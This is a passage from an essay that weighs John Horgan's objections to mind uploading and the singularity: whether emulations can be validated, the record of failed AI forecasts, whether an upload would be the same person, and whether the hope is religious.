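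The "digital sphinx" of that headline is an experiment that shows how easily such a demonstration can mislead. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's nervous system to the body of a virtual fly. They randomly connected the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements that matched those of real flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring cannot have contained instructions for walking, and all the learning took place in the added network. Brunton and colleagues conclude that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity", and argue that a randomly wired network would have worked just as well.

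Lifelike behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a faithful copy. Zanichelli and colleagues want stricter tests, in which a model must also predict brain activity its builders did not use to tune it, and respond as the real brain does when an experimenter disturbs particular cells. The field has not yet agreed on standards for such testing. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, called for some after the Eon announcement.

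Such tests are feasible for flies, since one fly can stand in for another. A human upload would have to match one particular brain, and scanning at this resolution destroys the brain, so engineers could not go back to stimulate a cell they were unsure about and see what it did. They would have to rely on recordings made before the scan, and at present recordings of single neurons in people come from tiny regions of patients' brains. The upload's family could question it about the past, which would test more than a fly's walk does but would still leave most of the brain unchecked. Hanson's reply to Horgan does not address this problem, because a programmer emulating an old computer can always run it alongside the emulator.

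### The 1984 forecasts and the AI of 2026

Horgan also argues from the record of failed predictions. On the Scientific American podcast in 2008, he recalled a 1984 special issue of IEEE Spectrum full of forecasts about expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. He had edited an article for it by Frederick Hayes-Roth, an AI researcher who expected computers to become doctors, lawyers, pilots, air traffic controllers and businessmen, and thought people might be left to work as psychotherapists, helping one another cope with the super-smart machines. Glenn Zorpette, Spectrum's executive editor, said that none of the issue's predictions had come true, and Horgan agreed. Horgan said AI's cycles of hype and collapse were one reason he was so sceptical about the singularity.

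This argument is much weaker now than it was in 2008. In late 2026, AI systems often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for generations. They have not taken over the professions on Hayes-Roth's list, although they do part of the work in several of them. Hayes-Roth was wrong about both the date and the method, since today's systems learn from huge amounts of data instead of following specialists' rules. Repeated missed forecasts are a good reason to distrust the next predicted date, but they are weak evidence that something is impossible. Anyone who had concluded from the failures up to 2008 that computers would never do this kind of work would also have been wrong.

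Progress in AI does little to bring uploading closer, however. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, and their developers don't need to measure neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI as "fundamentally different" from brain emulation despite the similar terminology. AI's success may even remove a reason to build emulations. Hanson imagined them becoming cheap enough to replace people in almost every job, but if ordinary AI can do those jobs first, employers won't need to copy anyone's brain.

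AI does help as a laboratory tool. Neuron-tracing software is a large part of why the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen to $100, from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm. Finding out how living cells behave is slower. Zeleznikow-Johnston expects a true fly upload to take years more of guiding glass electrodes into single neurons, one cell type after another. AI may speed up that work too, but people will still have to do the experiments.

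Horgan could make a better argument from the record of brain simulation. The ten years Henry Markram gave for building a human brain ended in 2019 without one being built. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which took up related goals in 2013 with about €1 billion, did not build one either. A companion guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report acknowledges that several of the original goals of Markram's Blue Brain project proved harder to reach than expected. Uploading depends on this technology, so these failures are a good reason to distrust promises of an upload within a decade or two. They are much weaker evidence against Hanson's estimate, which still has ninety years to run.

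## Whether an upload would be the same person, and whether the hope is religious

A perfect working model of a brain would not save anyone from death if it had no mind, or if its mind belonged to a new person. On the Scientific American podcast in 2008, Horgan said that AI researchers make "a tremendous assumption" when they treat the mind as a program that someone could move from the skull to a laptop. He said the mind may be software, but perhaps software that "can only run in this particular stuff within which it evolved." The host, Steve Mirsky, added that the whole body contributes to consciousness. Reading the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio had convinced Mirsky that an uploaded person in an artificial body would be "literally insane".

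A very good artificial body would address Mirsky's worry, and Kurzweil had already said an upload would need one. Horgan's worry is harder to assess. He may have meant that no computer could ever do what a brain does, but he gave no example of anything in the brain that a computer could not calculate. Still, a computer might do everything a brain does and feel nothing. Philosophers call such a being a zombie. In *Can You Live Forever?*, the science journalist Carl Zimmer describes the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, where the philosopher David Chalmers said that uploading "is going to suck" for anyone who ends up as a zombie. Chalmers did not expect uploads to be zombies, because he saw "no difference in principle between neurons and silicon." Horgan's "perhaps" is reasonable, since nobody has shown whether Chalmers is right.

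Fifteen years after the podcast, Horgan (2023) tried out the opposite idea in *Free Will and ChatGPT-Me*. He describes himself as a program that turns prompts into all-too-predictable columns. The program runs on brain cells instead of silicon, "but so what?" He compares it to a hockey stick, which is a hockey stick whether it is made of wood or aluminium.

Horgan presents the idea as a fear that comes over him late at night, and he admits to an "annoying tendency to make assertions and take them back," so the column is not a retraction. The hockey stick comparison is also incomplete, because anything that handles a puck properly is a hockey stick, but it is much less clear that anything that writes like Horgan is Horgan. A program trained only on his columns would be an imitation, like the language model trained on a diary. Still, he evidently doesn't find it absurd that what a mind is made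 of might make no difference.

### Minsky's backup copy

Horgan's other argument against separating minds from brains comes from the day he spent with Marvin Minsky at MIT in May 1993. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* (Horgan, 2026) is a revised version of the profile he wrote for *The End of Science*. Minsky had no patience with people who thought the mind could not be explained. He dismissed consciousness as a "trivial" issue that he had already solved. He said it was a kind of short-term memory, and that computer programs whose processing could be retraced were far more conscious than people.

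He was enthusiastic about turning people into digital minds, partly because having a "backup copy" of himself would make it safer to take risks such as trying LSD or converting to a religion. He considered conversion very dangerous because he thought it could quickly ruin a person's brain.

Minsky also said he would love to know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma feels when he plays, but doubted that this was possible. To feel what Ma feels, Minsky would need all of Ma's memories. Anyone with all of Ma's memories would be Ma, so Minsky would no longer be there to enjoy the experience. Horgan calls this an "astonishing admission" and infers from it that minds are "irreducible and unknowable."

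Minsky was consistent in wanting a copy of himself while doubting that he could share Ma's experience of a concert. Sharing that experience would involve two people, whereas a backup has to preserve only the experience of the person it came from. His reasoning even supports the backup, because if having all of Ma's memories is enough to make someone Ma, then a computer with all of Minsky's memories would be Minsky.

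The example does suggest that outsiders could never find out directly whether an upload feels anything, or what it feels. But the same is true of other people, and we don't usually conclude that they are irreducible.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was more hopeful about sharing experience. Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, predicted that uploaded people would exchange skills and recollections by merging selected memories. Minsky could then have had some of Ma's memories and remained mostly himself. But Moravec acknowledged that in the long run people would remember mainly what had happened to others, and that "the very concept of you will become fuzzy".

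### Does the scan kill the original?

A more serious objection comes from the philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Horgan interviewed in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* (2020). Horgan called her views provocative but did not say whether he agreed. Schneider discusses the television comedy *Upload*, in which a fatally injured man named Nathan has his brain scanned and wakes up in a digital heaven run for profit. She argues that Nathan would not survive even if the technology worked perfectly, because the scan destroys his brain. The being that wakes up is at best a "digital doppelganger", which might or might not be conscious.

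The possibility of duplicates strengthens her case. Suppose a technician loads Nathan's scan into two computers, and both uploads, A and B, wake up with his memories. If both were Nathan, they would be the same person. But A can be in pain while B is comfortable, so they are two people and cannot both be Nathan. Since neither has a better claim than the other, one might conclude that neither is Nathan. One might also conclude that a single upload would not have been Nathan, since whether he is alive should hardly depend on whether a second computer exists.

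Moravec had an answer long before the interview. In his procedure, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a fully conscious patient and maps a clump of about 100 neurons without damaging them. It writes a program that models the clump and feeds the program the same signals that the cells receive. When the outputs match, the surgeon installs relays that can switch the program in and the cells out. The patient presses a button a few times to work the relays. If he notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the cells and moves on to the next clump.

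A human brain would need about 860 million of these replacements. By the end the skull is empty, yet the patient has never lost consciousness or even his train of thought. Anyone who thinks the patient has died ought to be able to say roughly when. Chalmers recommended the same method at the Singularity Summit, "neuron by neuron, staying conscious throughout."

Schneider doesn't think uploading gradually solves the problem. She imagines a shop in 2040 that sells a product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If a self depends on a working brain, a customer who replaces too much of it will "at some point" kill himself. She calls this "brain drain". She doesn't say which replacement chip would be fatal, but her argument doesn't need an exact threshold, because a gradual change can be real without one, as when a man goes bald.

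The button is also a poorer test than it looks, because the program copies the brain signals that produce the patient's report that nothing has changed. He would say he felt fine whether or not some of his experience had disappeared.

Kenneth Hayworth, who advocates uploading, gives further reasons to distrust the button in *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010). He points out that a hiker who had a stroke in the brain area for understanding speech might notice nothing until he got home and his wife spoke to him. Some patients who lose the left half of their visual world to a stroke do not realize it. Hayworth concludes that unbroken awareness is a very unreliable sign that a person is still intact, and he therefore regards gradual transfer as an unnecessary complication.

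In his view, the important part of a person is their store of memories, in a broad sense that includes skills, habits of perception and a tendency to lose one's temper. Awareness from moment to moment is tiny by comparison and differs little between people. Two people who stand in the same corner of a room, looking the same way, have almost the same experience. Their memories make each of them unique, and engineers could copy those memories.

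Hayworth's best evidence is an operation that surgeons have performed since the late 1950s for aneurysms that are hard to reach. They cool the patient to about 10 degrees Celsius and stop the heart for up to an hour, during which the neurons stop signalling. The patient wakes up with the same memories and personality, so a person can survive a complete halt in brain activity. But the surgeons rewarm the same brain, so Schneider could accept this account of the operation and still deny that anyone survives a move to a different one.

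Hayworth tries to close this gap with a thought experiment about a man named John and a perfect copying machine. Before the copying, John agrees that it makes no difference which of the two resulting Johns a researcher jabs with a pin. Afterwards, the researcher announces that he will jab John A, which frightens John A and relieves John B. Hayworth takes this as proof that people are illogical about the self, because the two men are physically alike in every way that matters. But John A's fear is sensible, because once both men are awake they are two people with separate futures, and the pin will hurt only him.

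Moravec accepts this and gives up the idea that one person means one body. He compares a person to a message, which is still one message however many books print it. In his view, two copies of someone start as one person and become two as their experiences diverge. He argues that destroying one copy immediately kills nobody but that destroying one after a year is murder, and he cannot say where the line falls in between. His view answers the argument from duplicates, but only for someone willing to believe that a man destroyed a second after being copied loses nothing.

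No experiment could settle the matter, because an upload would remember Nathan's life and insist that it was Nathan whether Schneider or Hayworth was right. Hayworth comes close to conceding this when he says that science supplies facts, not values, and that how much weight to give stored memories versus passing awareness is "just personal preference". Yet he also says that people who turn uploading down will have been killed by bad philosophy, which is a harsh judgment if the choice is a matter of preference.

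Moravec doubted that even successful uploads would last, writing that "an immortal cannot hope to survive unchanged." He thought they would have to keep replacing parts of themselves to keep up with competitors, until little of the original was left.

### "A religious rather than a scientific vision"

Horgan's best-known charge against hopes for digital immortality is that they are religious. In the 2016 Scientific American article, after arguing that the neural code is unknown, he calls the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He quotes the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, who called it "the rapture for nerds". Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* applies a version of the joke to Kurzweil's 2005 book.

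Horgan (2009) had made the charge more angrily in *Ray Kurzweil's vision of a 'Singularity'*, an essay published in Newsweek that May under the heading "Science Cult". He warned that the last thing humanity needed was "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science." He has continued the theme in his online journal, with "Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?" in November 2024 and "The Singularity Cult" in October 2025.

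Horgan admits that he feels the longing too. He opens the 2016 article by mentioning his age, 62, his grey hair and his trick knee, and confesses that "part of me wants very much to believe" that the singularity is near. In 2009 he wrote that part of him found Kurzweil's prophecies highly entertaining, and that he enjoyed wondering what it would be like to have an IQ of 1,000 or to be software that could redesign itself. But his "grown-up, responsible part" was worried that so many smart people took the prophecies seriously.

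John Messerly replied in April 2016 on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He pointed out that a belief can come from a yearning and still be true. He also accused Horgan of discrediting technological immortality by associating it with the religious kind. He argued that religious immortality has no evidence behind it, while technological immortality rests on scientific possibilities. Horgan concedes this possibility in his own article, where he says that researchers who cracked the neural code could in principle make even "psychic uploading" a reality.

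Messerly is right that wanting uploading to work is not evidence for or against it, and that it is inconsistent to call uploading a possible result of neuroscience and also dismiss it as pseudoscience. But a strong wish for it to work is a good reason to check the evidence carefully, and scientific possibility is not yet a reason to expect it within one's own lifetime.

Scholars of religion have studied the resemblance. Robert Geraci sees an "apocalyptic theology" in popular books on robotics and AI. He writes that their authors almost all reject the God of the Bible but borrow Jewish and Christian themes of salvation to give their books authority. Cole-Turner, in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compares Kurzweil's forecasts with those of Hal Lindsey, an evangelical writer who described the end times in detail and said they would come within a generation.

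The comparison with religion is most damaging when applied to the timetable. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, the year for which he predicts the singularity. *Transcend*, the 2009 book he wrote with the physician Terry Grossman, advises readers to stay alive for twenty years to benefit from treatments that will keep them alive for another twenty, and so on. It recommends 500 milligrams of vitamin C a day and, according to Zimmer, cites a small study of precancerous cells in dishes as evidence that the vitamin helps against cancer. The book mentions none of the large trials in people. In one, published the same year, Harvard researchers followed 7,627 women for a decade. Half of the women took that dose, which had no overall effect on how many developed cancer or died of it. It is reasonable to suspect Kurzweil of wishful thinking, because his predicted dates fall within his own possible lifespan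 and he cites an encouraging study of cells but no large trial in people.

The charge that the hope is religious fits some believers and their predicted dates much better than it fits the idea of uploading, and it would be unfair to extend it to everyone who studies the subject. Anders Sandberg, who spoke about brain emulation at the 2009 summit, treated uploading as a scientific hypothesis. He said he found it "pretty likely" that a complete simulation would produce a mind, but he admitted that he had no evidence and said he wanted to test the idea. Hayworth expects uploading to be commonplace by about 2110, too late to save him unless someone preserves his brain in the meantime.

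### Ridicule, evidence and distraction

Horgan's *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American in June 2010, attacks a long article on Kurzweil in the New York Times's Sunday business section. It calls the article a "puff piece" and objects to the implication that the singularity deserves respect because accomplished people believe in it. Bill Gates had praised Kurzweil's books, and Google's founders had helped him set up Singularity University, whose courses cost as much as $25,000. Horgan replied that he knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

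This is a sound point, but the fervour of believers is no more evidence against a claim than their intelligence is evidence for it. Horgan also called the 2008 summit, where he had debated Kurzweil, "a revival meeting for the faithful", and wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own predictions or was just selling books, lectures and health supplements. The only evidence of insincerity Horgan offered was that Kurzweil had things to sell.

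The writer Aaron Saenz objected in 2010 that ridicule is not argument. That fits Horgan's remarks about revival meetings, but Horgan also made an argument in the column. Kurzweil had claimed that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it appears, because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that neuroscientists and geneticists kept discovering deeper levels of complexity, and that medicine had gained very little from the human genome ten years after its first draft.

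Kurzweil's figure is also of little use for uploading, because the genome holds instructions for growing a brain but none of the memories the brain acquires later. If each of 90 trillion synapses stored just one bit, together they would hold about 11 trillion bytes, more than 200,000 times the size of the compressed genome.

The Newsweek essay relies on the same kind of evidence, much of which is now out of date. Horgan cited Minsky's complaint that computers could not tell cats from dogs, and he noted that none of hundreds of gene-therapy trials had been an unqualified success. Computers now tell cats from dogs easily, and regulators have approved gene therapies for several inherited diseases. His conclusion that it was absurd to proclaim immortality imminent has held up much better, because there is still no treatment that stops ageing.

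Horgan's last complaint is practical. In 2016 he wrote that scientists and engineers should be working on serious problems such as poverty, climate change, nuclear proliferation and epidemics, not on "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". He did not estimate how many engineers or how much money had been diverted to pursuing the singularity.

The 2009 summit offers at least one counterexample. Ed Boyden of MIT described how he and Alan Horsager had used optogenetics on the retinas of mice blind from birth. In a water maze, the treated mice found a lit platform almost as often as healthy mice did. Boyden hoped to treat blind people the same way and was not thinking much about enhancing anyone's brain.

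The neuroscientist Olaf Sporns, who builds computer models of the brain's large-scale network, gave Zimmer a narrower, more defensible version of the complaint. He thought it ridiculous to expect such models to capture an individual's mind, and said that talk of uploading distracted people from what the models could teach, such as which arrangements of connections allow a network to think. Other researchers told Zimmer that the talk gave false hope to the sick. These are objections to the way people promote uploading. Messerly answered that cracking the neural code might help to solve most of humanity's other problems, but that is a defence of neuroscience, which Horgan had not asked anyone to give up.

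The advocates come closest to religion on the question of identity, which evidence cannot settle. Schneider, who thinks uploading would only create a double, told Horgan that if she were dying of a brain tumour she might still "make a leap of faith" and try brain chips. Hayworth calls Christianity, Islam and Judaism "cults", but notes that his own view of the self has parallels in Hindu philosophy and says it gives him a strong spiritual bond with all of humanity. Moravec wrote that his position has "clear dualistic implications", because a mind that can move between machines exists apart from any of them. He also wondered whether such a mind would need a machine at all, but chose not to pursue the idea.
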